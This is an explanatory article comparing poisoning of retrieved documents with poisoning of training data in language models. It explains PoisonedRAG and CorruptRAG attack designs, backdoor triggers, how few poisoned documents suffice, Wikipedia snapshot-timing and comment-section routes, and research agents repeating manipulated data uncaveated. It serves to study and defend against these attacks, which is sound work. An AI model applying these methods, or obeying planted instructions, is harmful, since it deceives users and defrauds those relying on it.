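# How long poisoned training data and poisoned retrieved content corrupt AI systems, and how each is removed

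## How does poisoning training data differ from poisoning retrieved content?

Poisoning an AI system means corrupting it by planting text where the system will take it in. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text at two times. During training, it learns from an enormous collection of documents and keeps what it has learned. Later, when someone asks a question, the software around the model may look up a few documents and pass them to the model along with the question. An attacker who plants text in either the training documents or the retrieved ones can change the answers. Readers of a wrong answer usually cannot tell which documents were poisoned, but the falsehood is stored in a different place in each case and has to be removed differently.

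### How a model learns from text

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training sets. Pretraining, the first stage, uses by far the most text. The training program gives the model a passage, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and then adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have scored higher. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model writes fluently and can answer questions about much of the text it was trained on. Nothing in the model records which document changed which weight. Each sentence changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and these changes combine with those from many other sentences in the same weights.

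A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. It learns to do so in the later stages of training, together called post-training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, as its example. InstructGPT's developers first fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a small, carefully prepared set of good answers. They then collected human judgements about which of several answers was better, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that the second model scored highly. A company that adopts a finished model may fine-tune it again on its own documents.

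Attackers can poison data at each stage of training. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights needs about 11 trillion tokens of text to make the best use of its training compute. Developers scrape this text from wherever they can, and there is too much for any staff to read. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a listed domain and replace its pages. Post-training sets are far smaller, but developers often gather them from large numbers of people, some of whom may be hostile.

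After training stops, the model's weights do not change while it answers questions, whatever text the conversation contains.

### How a system looks things up

A trained model has no information about events after its training data ends or about a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies this information by fetching relevant passages from a document store and giving them to the model with the question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to attack such systems, describes this procedure formally.

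Before anyone asks anything, the operator's software splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long. A smaller model, the encoder, turns each passage into an embedding: a long list of numbers, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The passages and their embeddings together make up the index. When a question $Q$ arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too, and the retriever scores every passage $T_i$ by how close the two embeddings lie:

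$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\ f_T(T_i)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages (which may be the same encoder), and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures closeness, such as by the cosine of the angle between the two lists treated as vectors. The retriever keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores, where $k$ is small, often five or ten. The system places those passages in the model's input with the question and the operator's standing instructions, and the model writes its answer from this input.

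The retrieval score measures only similarity of meaning, so it doesn't account for whether a passage is true or who wrote it. Working systems add other steps. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count six stages between the raw sources and the delivered answer, including a second ranking of the retrieved passages. An operator can add checks at any stage, but the basic design doesn't require them.

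The NIST glossary notes that RAG lets people change a system's knowledge without retraining the model. Operators like this because a new price list takes effect as soon as it enters the index, but a forged price list takes effect just as quickly.

### What the attacks are called

An attacker poisons training data by writing or altering some of the examples a model learns from, so that the model's weights come to encode behaviour the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues sort these attacks by their effect. Availability attacks make the model worse overall, and ordinary performance tests usually detect them. Targeted attacks change the output on a small number of chosen inputs and are much harder to defend against.

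A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace the idea to image recognition, where an attacker digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures to teach a classifier to misread signs with the sticker. In text, the trigger can be a rare string of letters or even a style of sentence. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so a tester who does not know the trigger sees nothing wrong. Some attacks need no trigger, because the attacker corrupts the training examples on one subject and waits for honest users to ask about it, without altering what they type.

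Retrieval poisoning plants text in documents that a system looks up when it answers, without changing the model's weights. The planted text can state something false, which the model then repeats, or it can instruct the model to do something, such as recommend a certain product or avoid mentioning a certain source. *RAG Poisoning*, from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, includes both in its definition.

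The planted instruction is an indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection means adding commands to a model's input that compete with the operator's. In the indirect kind, the attacker hides the commands in a web page, email or stored file that the model reads, instead of typing them into the system. This works because a language model receives instructions and content as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command.

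Planted instructions and planted falsehoods pose different problems for defenders. An instruction can affect far more than answers about the subject of the document that carries it. If the assistant can send email, an attacker can use an instruction in a supplier's brochure to try to make it forward the user's messages. A false statement affects only the answers that draw on it, but it is harder to spot, because a wrong account number, for example, looks just like a right one. Commands to a machine look out of place in a brochure, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions at a very high rate with few false alarms.

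The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, from March 2025, blurs this distinction. Its glossary defines poisoning attacks as interference during the training stage, which would leave out planted documents. Yet the taxonomy has an entry for "knowledge base poisoning", with PoisonedRAG as an example, and classifies it as indirect prompt injection. This makes sense in terms of what the attacker controls, since knowledge base poisoning and other indirect prompt injection both use an outside resource that the model reads when it answers. It makes less sense in terms of why the attack works. A model that never followed instructions in the documents it read would resist planted instructions but still repeat planted falsehoods, because it would be using the documents as its designers intended.

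Other sources define poisoning differently. Fendley and colleagues use the word only for attacks on training and fine-tuning, but note that researchers disagree even about those. Some mean only planting data, while others include tampering with the training procedure and handing over the finished model, which NIST calls model poisoning. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, uses a broader definition. Its entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers the manipulation of "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data", which is broad enough to include a page planted in an index. OWASP also has a separate entry for weaknesses in embeddings and retrieval, and its 2026 edition appears to keep the two apart, judging by the list in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. MITRE separates the attacks most clearly, by what the attacker corrupts,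 with one entry for planted documents and another, *Poison Training Data*, for corrupted datasets.

The encoder in a RAG system is also a trained model, and Xu and colleagues describe attacks that train a backdoor into it, so that a trigger in the question makes the system retrieve the attacker's passages. These attacks target retrieval, but the backdoor is in the encoder's weights, and they count as training-data poisoning when the attacker uses poisoned samples to create it.

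Researchers measure both attacks by their attack success rate, the share of relevant tests in which the system does what the attacker wanted. What counts as a relevant test varies. Zou and colleagues pick $M$ questions in advance, choose a false answer $R_i$ for each question $Q_i$, and compute

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of questions } Q_i \text{ that the system answers with } R_i}{M}$$

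A backdoor's success rate is naturally measured on inputs that contain the trigger, and it means little without the model's performance on clean inputs. Retrieval attacks also vary in their targets. In 31 of the 64 attack papers surveyed by Xu and colleagues, the attack has an aggregate target, such as any future question about a given company, rather than a list of questions fixed beforehand. A high success rate on known questions does not carry over to that harder task, and the rate for a planted document is not directly comparable with the rate for a backdoor.

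### An illustration: the supplier's bank details

In a hypothetical case, a company's finance staff use an assistant built on a language model. A clerk about to pay an invoice asks it for a supplier's bank details, and the assistant gives a thief's account number.

In case A, the thief planted a page in the company's index by sending in a document that looked like a routine notice of changed bank details. Somebody saved it to a shared folder, and the indexing software picked it up overnight. The clerk's question is close in meaning to the page, so the retriever ranks the page among the best $k$ passages, and the model copies the number from it. The model itself is not corrupted, so another firm could use the same one on the same day, with its own index, and get correct answers.

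In case B, the index is clean. The thief planted samples in the model's training data, perhaps invoices and letters that paired the supplier's name with the false account number, and training stored that pairing in the model's weights. Suppose the index has no page about this supplier's account, so the model answers from what it learned in training. It will then give the false number when an ordinary question names the supplier. A more careful thief would use a backdoor, so that the model gave the false number only when the question also mentioned, say, an overdue payment, and an auditor who asked the ordinary question would not find the problem.

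The clerk sees the same sentence on the screen in both cases, but the corruption seems to be stored differently. In case A it is in a record that an administrator can delete, while in case B it is spread over the model's weights, where there is no record to delete. If that is right, retrieval poisoning should be quicker to carry out and to undo than training-data poisoning.

There are reasons to doubt both halves of that claim. In case A, the false page may exist in several copies. The assistant may also have saved the number to a memory that it consults in later sessions, a route that MITRE lists separately under *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. In case B, developers keep training their models and replace them with new ones, and either step might remove the poison. Researchers are also working on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen samples from a trained model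 without retraining it from scratch.

Poisoning training data and poisoning retrieved content differ in how long the attack lasts, whom it affects and how it is removed. An attack's persistence is how long it keeps working and which later changes to the system it survives. For poisoned models, Fendley and colleagues define persistence as the survival of the behaviour through changes such as further training on clean data and attempts at defence. A planted document may stop working if somebody edits the page, rebuilds the index or asks the question in different words.

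The planted page in case A reaches the people who query one company's index, whereas a poisoned model can pass its fault to every product that other firms build on it. The difference is smaller if the page is on the public web, where many assistants may fetch it.

Remedy covers how to get rid of the false number, what that costs, and how to confirm that it worked. In case A, the administrator first has to find the page. In case B, the company may have no access to the training data, and then only the model's developer can look for the samples.

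## How does a planted document change an answer, and for how long?

A planted document in the index changes an answer only if it meets two conditions, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The retriever must rank the document among the $k$ passages it fetches for the question, and the model must then follow it over the other passages. In the supplier example, the clerk got a thief's account number because the thief's page met both conditions for the clerk's question.

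### The two conditions

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker searches for the set of planted texts that gives the highest attack success rate over the $M$ target questions, where $R_i$ is again the false answer chosen for question $Q_i$. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the honest document store, $\Gamma$ the set of all planted texts, and $\mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ the $k$ passages that the retriever fetches from the two combined. The attacker wants the $\Gamma$ that gives the largest value of

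$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i;\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big) = R_i\Big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 when it doesn't. A planted text can raise the rate only if it gets into $\mathcal{E}$ (the retrieval condition) and then makes the model output $R_i$ (the generation condition).

An attacker who can see neither the store nor the model can't solve this problem directly, so Zou and colleagues give each planted text two parts. The first keeps the text close in meaning to the target question. The second is a short passage, written by a language model, that presents the false answer as fact.

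In a 2024 study that made the attack well known, researchers planted five texts for each target question in a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages used with a standard test set called Natural Questions. The system fetched five passages per question and answered using Google's PaLM 2 model. It gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. On two other collections, of 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, the figures were 99% and 91%.

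In the same experiments, texts that met only one condition rarely produced the false answer. The retriever always fetched a text that merely repeated the question, but the false answer appeared in only 3% of cases. A text tuned only to steer the model succeeded in 2% of cases, because the retriever never fetched it. A plain false passage, with nothing added to help the retriever find it, succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions and every time on one of the other collections. Attackers may need little technique, since a false statement about the right subject already resembles questions about that subject.

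The 97% comes from a test with five planted texts and five places to fill, so the model often saw only the attacker's material. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that such a test measures whether a model follows a context the attacker controls, and shows little about how it weighs conflicting evidence. The attacker's share of the whole store is also a poor guide to the danger. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports tests where five targeted documents made up only 0.10–0.14% of a collection, yet cut a standard score for the quality of the top results from 0.465 to 0.183 on one collection and from 0.267 to 0.160 on another. The scores fell because the planted documents displaced good ones for the question under attack.

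### A single document, and attacks on whole topics

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 50 ordinary questions it examined had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five. Five planted texts would easily outnumber the genuine ones, but they are more work to plant and easier to notice. The paper's proposed attack, CorruptRAG, uses one planted text per question.

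A single planted text has to outweigh several accurate passages. CorruptRAG's text does this by describing the correct answer as outdated and the false answer as confirmed by the latest data. Across four OpenAI models on Natural Questions, it succeeded 85–97% of the time, against 52–69% for a single PoisonedRAG text. The retriever fetched each kind of text for 98% or 99% of the questions, so the gain came almost entirely from how the text affected the model's answer once retrieved. Because retrieval is used largely to supply newer information, it is hard for the model to dismiss a text's claim to be newer.

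Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the question in advance, but real users word their questions in many ways. Xu and colleagues' survey describes several attacks that aim at a whole subject instead. UniC-RAG clusters many different target questions and optimises a small set of texts to serve them. MIRAGE simulates different kinds of user to guess what people will ask. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) applies the idea to agents that break one request into many web searches. The attacker can't predict the searches, so the passage planted on a publicly editable page has to suit a cluster of related queries.

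*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often texts planted for one question were retrieved for others, using a small index of 600 newsgroup posts on eight topics. The retriever fetched the planted texts for 75–88% of the questions they were written for, 12–38% of other questions on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated questions. This suggests that a planted falsehood mostly stays within its subject, but the test measured only retrieval, not how often the answers were false, and a planted text has few others to outrank in an index this small.

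### Newer models and more realistic systems

Success rates in later tests vary widely, and most are lower than the early ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks under the same conditions. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with the original 97%. They attribute the gap mainly to the change of model. All ten models they compared were vulnerable, though Anthropic's Claude resisted markedly better than the rest.

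Korn kept the model fixed (GPT-5-mini) and varied the system around it, planting one document for each of 921 questions. In a standard system that fetches ten passages and answers once, a CorruptRAG text produced the false answer on 81.9% of the questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. An agent that could run further searches gave the false answer to 43.8%, and a system that wrote code to search and compare about 2,600 passages from whole articles gave it to 24.4%. Without the attack, all three systems were about 92% accurate. The code-writing system's lower rate could come from better checking or from having one false passage mixed in with thousands of unpoisoned ones, and Korn's design can't fully separate the two.

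Korn also tested an ordinary false passage that was not optimized for retrieval, roughly like an honest mistake in a company's files. The standard system retrieved it for about 61.5% of questions and gave the false answer in 52.1% of those cases. Over all questions, Korn measured a false-answer rate of 32.8%, close to the 32% obtained by multiplying those two rates.

Whether a planted document meets the generation condition depends heavily on the model and on the kind of falsehood. *RAGStress* (2026) compared five models on the same corrupted passages and reports large differences in whether they followed the passages or their own knowledge. A model's accuracy without retrieval did not reliably predict how well it resisted the corrupted passages. Moderate contradictions sometimes did more damage than obvious ones, perhaps because models are more likely to reject a passage that contains an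 obvious contradiction.

How often a planted document is retrieved varies even more between systems. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) tested planted review pages meant to steer recommendations, using a keyword-based retriever and one based on embeddings. The attack succeeded on 30–57% of queries with the keyword-based retriever and 1–31% with the embedding-based one. The embedding-based retriever helped by returning planted pages less often. Once a planted page reached the model, the model still picked the attacker's choice 49–66% of the time in every set-up with enough cases to measure.

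The most realistic of these tests involved research agents. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, altered real datasets and put them in private repositories on public data platforms, where they looked public to the agents. They asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to research five topics without mentioning any dataset. The agents fetched the altered data in 84.22% of 450 runs. The final write-up presented the false finding without a caveat in 49.56% of runs, or about 59% of the runs that fetched the data. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6%. Gemini was misled most often (62.0% of its runs) and Codex least often (31.3%). Some agents that found both versions of a dataset questioned the methods of the genuine one.

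Some reported success rates are much lower, but they depend on how success is defined. In one set of tests in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), only 3 of 50 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the retriever fetched the planted documents and the attack was stealthy. In one collection, the retriever also fetched the planted documents for ordinary questions, so every attack there failed the stealth requirement.

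### When the effect stops

Retrieval poisoning leaves the weights unchanged, so the false answer depends on the document reaching the model each time. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested this by altering passages after retrieval, and scored only questions that the system had answered correctly from clean passages. With one, two and three altered passages, the model failed 35.7%, 54.0% and 72.0% of the time. In 418 further cases, the test software attempted an alteration but found nothing to change, and the failure rate was 0.4%. Many of the failures were refusals to answer, and the model adopted the altered answer in at most 23.5% of cases.

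The attack therefore ends for new questions as soon as the retriever stops fetching the document, unless the assistant has saved the false claim to a lasting memory. Ordinary maintenance can stop the retriever from fetching the document in several ways, even if nobody has detected the attack.

Newer documents can outrank the planted one. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added a medium amount of further texts containing the correct answers to their test collections, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11%, and that of CorruptRAG's stronger version fell from 88% to 50%. With a large amount, the rates fell to 3% and 20%. The planted texts dropped in the ranking, and those that kept their places were retrieved alongside more texts with the correct answer.

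But the new documents have to be about the same subject. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a study of fluent planted texts that are hard to spot, tested what happened when the collection grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, mostly general Wikipedia text. The retriever still placed the planted document in the top ten for 74.2% of questions, down from 86.4%, and the attack's success rate fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. A company that doubles its index with unrelated files should expect little protection.

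Rebuilding the index can also remove the document if someone has since corrected or withdrawn the source page. Otherwise, the rebuild adds the false text again. A rebuild may also split documents at different points, which can separate a false statement from the words that made it match the question.

Changing the retrieval model weakens some planted documents more than others. In *SilentRetrieval*, the attacker tuned each document to one retriever, which placed it in the top ten for 84.6% of questions. Five other retrievers did so for 64.7% on average, and the attack's success rate fell from 57.5% to 39.3%. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG's simpler texts with three retrievers, and the attack succeeded 97%, 96% and 95% of the time. These texts probably transfer better because they rely on resembling the question, which any competent retriever can detect, rather than on the quirks of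 one retriever.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that attacks using planted documents were weaker in a chat system that rewrites each question using the earlier conversation, because the rewritten question matched the planted text less closely. Many of the attacks also failed against a system that skips retrieval when it determines that retrieval isn't needed.

A planted document can also keep working because nobody else writes about its subject, so it has no competing documents. Its wording matters too. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added extra correct texts, PoisonedRAG's success rate with a single planted text fell from 69% to 14%, but that of the basic version of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80%. A text that dismisses competing texts as out of date can benefit from there being many of them, at least until the model learns to check dates.

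The claim may also persist after the document is removed. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) examines how later writers reuse published articles, which can keep a disputed claim in circulation. Gyevnár and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which honest scientists publish conclusions drawn from the altered data and the attacker then cites those conclusions as independent findings. Removing the original page does not remove later articles that repeat the claim, and an index may still hold copies of the page.

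No study appears to have tracked how quickly a planted document's effect fades over weeks or months in a working system whose documents, retriever and users change. The comparisons above show how each change affects the success rate, but not how often the changes happen.

The closest thing to a measurement over time covers only seconds. Xu, Zhou and colleagues define poisoning exposure as the time from when a malicious item first becomes retrievable until the system stops returning it. They added poisoned items to a live index while questions were arriving. With no checks on new documents, the exposure lasted until the measurement ended, with a median of 49 poisoned retrievals per run. When the system checked documents after admitting them and the checks were running late, the median was 34. Hiding any document that had not passed its check within one second reduced the median to 7. Documents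 that wrongly passed the check stayed visible until the end. The experiment tested the speed of checking, and nothing in it was likely to outrank the poisoned items, so it can't show how quickly exposure would decline naturally. It does show that time alone has no effect, because a planted document remains equally retrievable as long as the index doesn't change.

### Counting the corrupted answers

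The two conditions and the length of exposure give a rough count of the damage. If an assistant answers $n$ questions a day, a share $s$ of them concern the target subject, the retriever fetches the document for a share $f$ of those, the model follows it in a share $a$ of the cases where it sees it, and the document stays for $d$ days, then the number of corrupted answers is

$$C = n \times s \times f \times a \times d$$

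Suppose the company's assistant answers 2,000 questions a day and 0.5% of them, or 10, concern the supplier's bank details. The retriever fetches the thief's page for 90% of those, or 9, and the model follows the page in 80% of those 9. That gives 7.2 corrupted answers a day, or 216 in total if an administrator deletes the page after 30 days. Deleting the page prevents more corrupted answers but doesn't undo what staff have already done based on earlier ones.

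The rates for $f$ and $a$ in this example are assumptions. Putting Korn's measured rates in their place, with the same 10 questions a day and 30 days, shows how much depends on the document and the system:

| Document and system | Fetched | Followed once fetched | Corrupted answers a day | Total in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 80% | 7.2 | 216 |
| Plain false passage, standard system (Korn) | 61.5% | 52.1% | 3.2 | 96 |
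| CorruptRAG text, standard system (Korn) | about 100% | 83.0% | 8.3 | 249 |
| CorruptRAG text, system that searches whole articles (Korn) | about 100% | 27.0% | 2.7 | 81 |

The formula assumes that every question has an independent chance $f$ of bringing up the poison, but a retriever usually gives the same result for the same words and the same index. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues ran each question eight times, closeness in meaning explained which questions brought up the poison, and repetition did not. The 90% is therefore better read as the share of wordings of the question that bring up the poison. A clerk whose usual wording falls in the other 10% may never see the false number, and an auditor who tests that wording fifty times will find nothing wrong.

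The formula also assumes that $f$ stays constant. Suppose that on day 11 the finance department, unaware of the attack, adds its own up-to-date page on the supplier, and the retriever then fetches the thief's page for only 20% of the relevant questions. The system gives 72 corrupted answers in the first ten days and 32 in the next twenty (1.6 a day), for a total of 104. The new page prevents more than half of the corrupted answers that would otherwise have occurred, but it also makes the remaining ones rare enough to be mistaken for ordinary errors.

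## How does poisoned training data get into a model's weights?

A planted document works only while the retriever keeps fetching it, but poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so it can still affect the model after training even if the text is deleted. In case B of the supplier example, the thief could take the forged invoices off the web the day after a developer copied them, and the trained model could still give out the thief's account number.

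### From poisoned samples to a backdoor

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the next token. Let $\theta$ be the full list of weights, $B$ a batch of training samples and $L(\theta; x)$ the loss on a sample $x$. In its simplest form, one update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x)$$

For each weight, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The training program applies this rule to every sample, whoever wrote it.

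Suppose a poisoned sample consists of some ordinary text, a rare string of letters and then gibberish. Training on this sample updates the weights to make gibberish more likely after the rare string, and perhaps slightly more likely everywhere else. Clean documents correct the wider damage because they contain ordinary text followed by more ordinary text. But hardly any of them contain the rare string, so hardly any updates make gibberish less likely after it. With enough poisoned samples, the string becomes a trigger that makes the model write gibberish, while the model still writes normal text when the string is absent.

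No single weight holds this rule, because each update changes a great many weights at once. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, work out the total change for an idealised case in which the loss is smooth and clean training ends at a well-defined minimum $\theta_0$. If poison makes up a small share $\varepsilon$ of the data, training ends instead at

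$$\theta_\varepsilon \approx \theta_0 - \varepsilon H^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient on poisoned data minus the average gradient on clean data, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the clean loss with respect to the weights. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ mixes the entries of $g$, so the shift in one weight generally depends on the gradients of many others. Real language models don't fully meet these assumptions, but the formula shows why inspecting the weights reveals little. To calculate the shift, an investigator would need $\theta_0$, the weights that the same training would have produced without the poison, and normally nobody has trained that model.

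### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier experiments usually gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison, which is a lot to insert unnoticed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attacker needs more poison as models grow.

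They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data at random positions. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by a trigger and then 400–900 randomly chosen tokens. Half of the models had about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest came from the two smallest sizes and had half or double that amount. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

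Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested each model by having it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They measured the perplexity of the output, which is high when the tokens are hard to predict. An increase of 50 already indicated visibly degraded text. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The last column below gives approximate values from the charts in Anthropic's own account of the study.

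| Weights | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had by far the highest share of poisoned training data but showed the weakest effect. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor trigger did nothing until the models had trained on about 100–125 poisoned documents, and then perplexity climbed steeply. Runs with 500 poisoned documents reached that point earlier in training than runs with 250. Halving or doubling the clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned documents required.

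The study doesn't establish why the number stays steady. The rarity of the trigger probably explains much of it, since training on extra clean text that never contains the trigger does little to weaken the model's learned response to it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned examples by clean text.

Further tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, used a different backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The number of poisoned samples again predicted success much better than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. But packing many poisoned samples into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. This fits the update rule above, because each batch yields only one update, however many poisoned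 samples it contains.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Each poisoned example had a counterpart without the trigger in which the assistant refused, so the trigger was what separated the two. They summarised the results with a fitted equation, where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned samples and $n$ is the size of the whole dataset:

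$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this equation, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations would fit the same range about as well. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to push the success rate past 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The learning rate mattered more than the size of the dataset. In the smallest dataset, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90.

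The figure of 250 comes from tests of simple behaviours and may not generalise. Writing gibberish requires no judgement, and researchers can measure it straight after pretraining. The main experiments ended there, without realistic post-training, and in smaller tests further clean training or alignment training weakened the backdoors. The study included no model above 13 billion weights, far below the largest in use.

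A newer experiment suggests that harder behaviours take much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then trained them on clean data to be agents that run commands on a computer. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. With a rare string as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts for the largest model. With 200 times as much poison, the average was 10.5%. They measured the finished agent, so the low rates may reflect what post-training removed as well as the difficulty of the behaviour.

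### Changing what a model believes

The false account number in case B has no trigger, so it is easier to find than a backdoor if an auditor thinks to ask about that supplier. It also competes with honest text on the same subject, which a backdoor with a rare trigger doesn't.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned data could change a model's brand preferences without a trigger. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text that included short passages praising Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They compared the probabilities the models gave to new sentences favouring each side. When trained without poison, the largest model gave the attacker's side the higher probability 52.5% of the time. Poison amounting to 0.001% of the training tokens raised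 this to 63.7%, and 0.1% raised it to 71.5%. Instruction tuning, the first step of post-training, removed most of the shift in the larger models.

At the 0.001% rate, the shift grew from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model also trained on 20 times as much text, which included about 520,000 tokens of poison instead of 26,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of more poison. The experiment also measured a preference between two well-known companies. A little-known supplier might be an easier target, because fewer accurate pages about it exist to contradict the false claims.

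A backdoor can take the form of a belief. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. The first was sample conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the reply contained the attacker's command. The second was ordinary-looking technical documents that stated as fact that the trigger situation calls for that command. With a plausible file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts after training on the documents, and on 3.2% after training on the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training replaces a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves a false belief uncorrected. The more effective poison may therefore also be harder to filter, because it reads like normal documentation.

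### How poison reaches a training set

In all these experiments, the poison was already in the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outsider could put it there, and its best-known method uses Wikipedia. Developers download snapshots of Wikipedia instead of copying the live site, and Wikipedia made these snapshots twice a month by going through the articles in a predictable order. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would probably disappear before the page was copied.

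Carlini and colleagues could predict when a Wikipedia snapshot would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could therefore edit the article just beforehand, and the false text would stay in that snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverted the edit. From 18 months of edit records, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that bans and limits on rapid editing would probably have kept a real attacker well below that figure. They also estimated that holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections from that day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

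Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets by spending $60 on expired web domains, because the datasets were distributed as lists of web addresses. They checked two datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none. Six of the ten datasets they studied have since added digital fingerprints of the original files, which let a downloader reject any file that has changed.

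Wikipedia is a small part of modern training data, about 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection. Graf and colleagues examined a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced real comments with poison in their own copies, and ran the copies through the text extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3. They estimated the chance that a poisoned comment on a randomly chosen page would end up in the training data as a product of three rates:

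$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept the planted comment on 71.9% of those, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for basic quality rules, English and overall quality. Overall, about 0.13% of pages made it through, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the collection.

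That estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them without an account, and spam protection that doesn't show in a page's code would block many more. Other developers use different filters. The target of 250 comes from the gibberish backdoor, whereas the comments in the filtering test were readable questions and answers.

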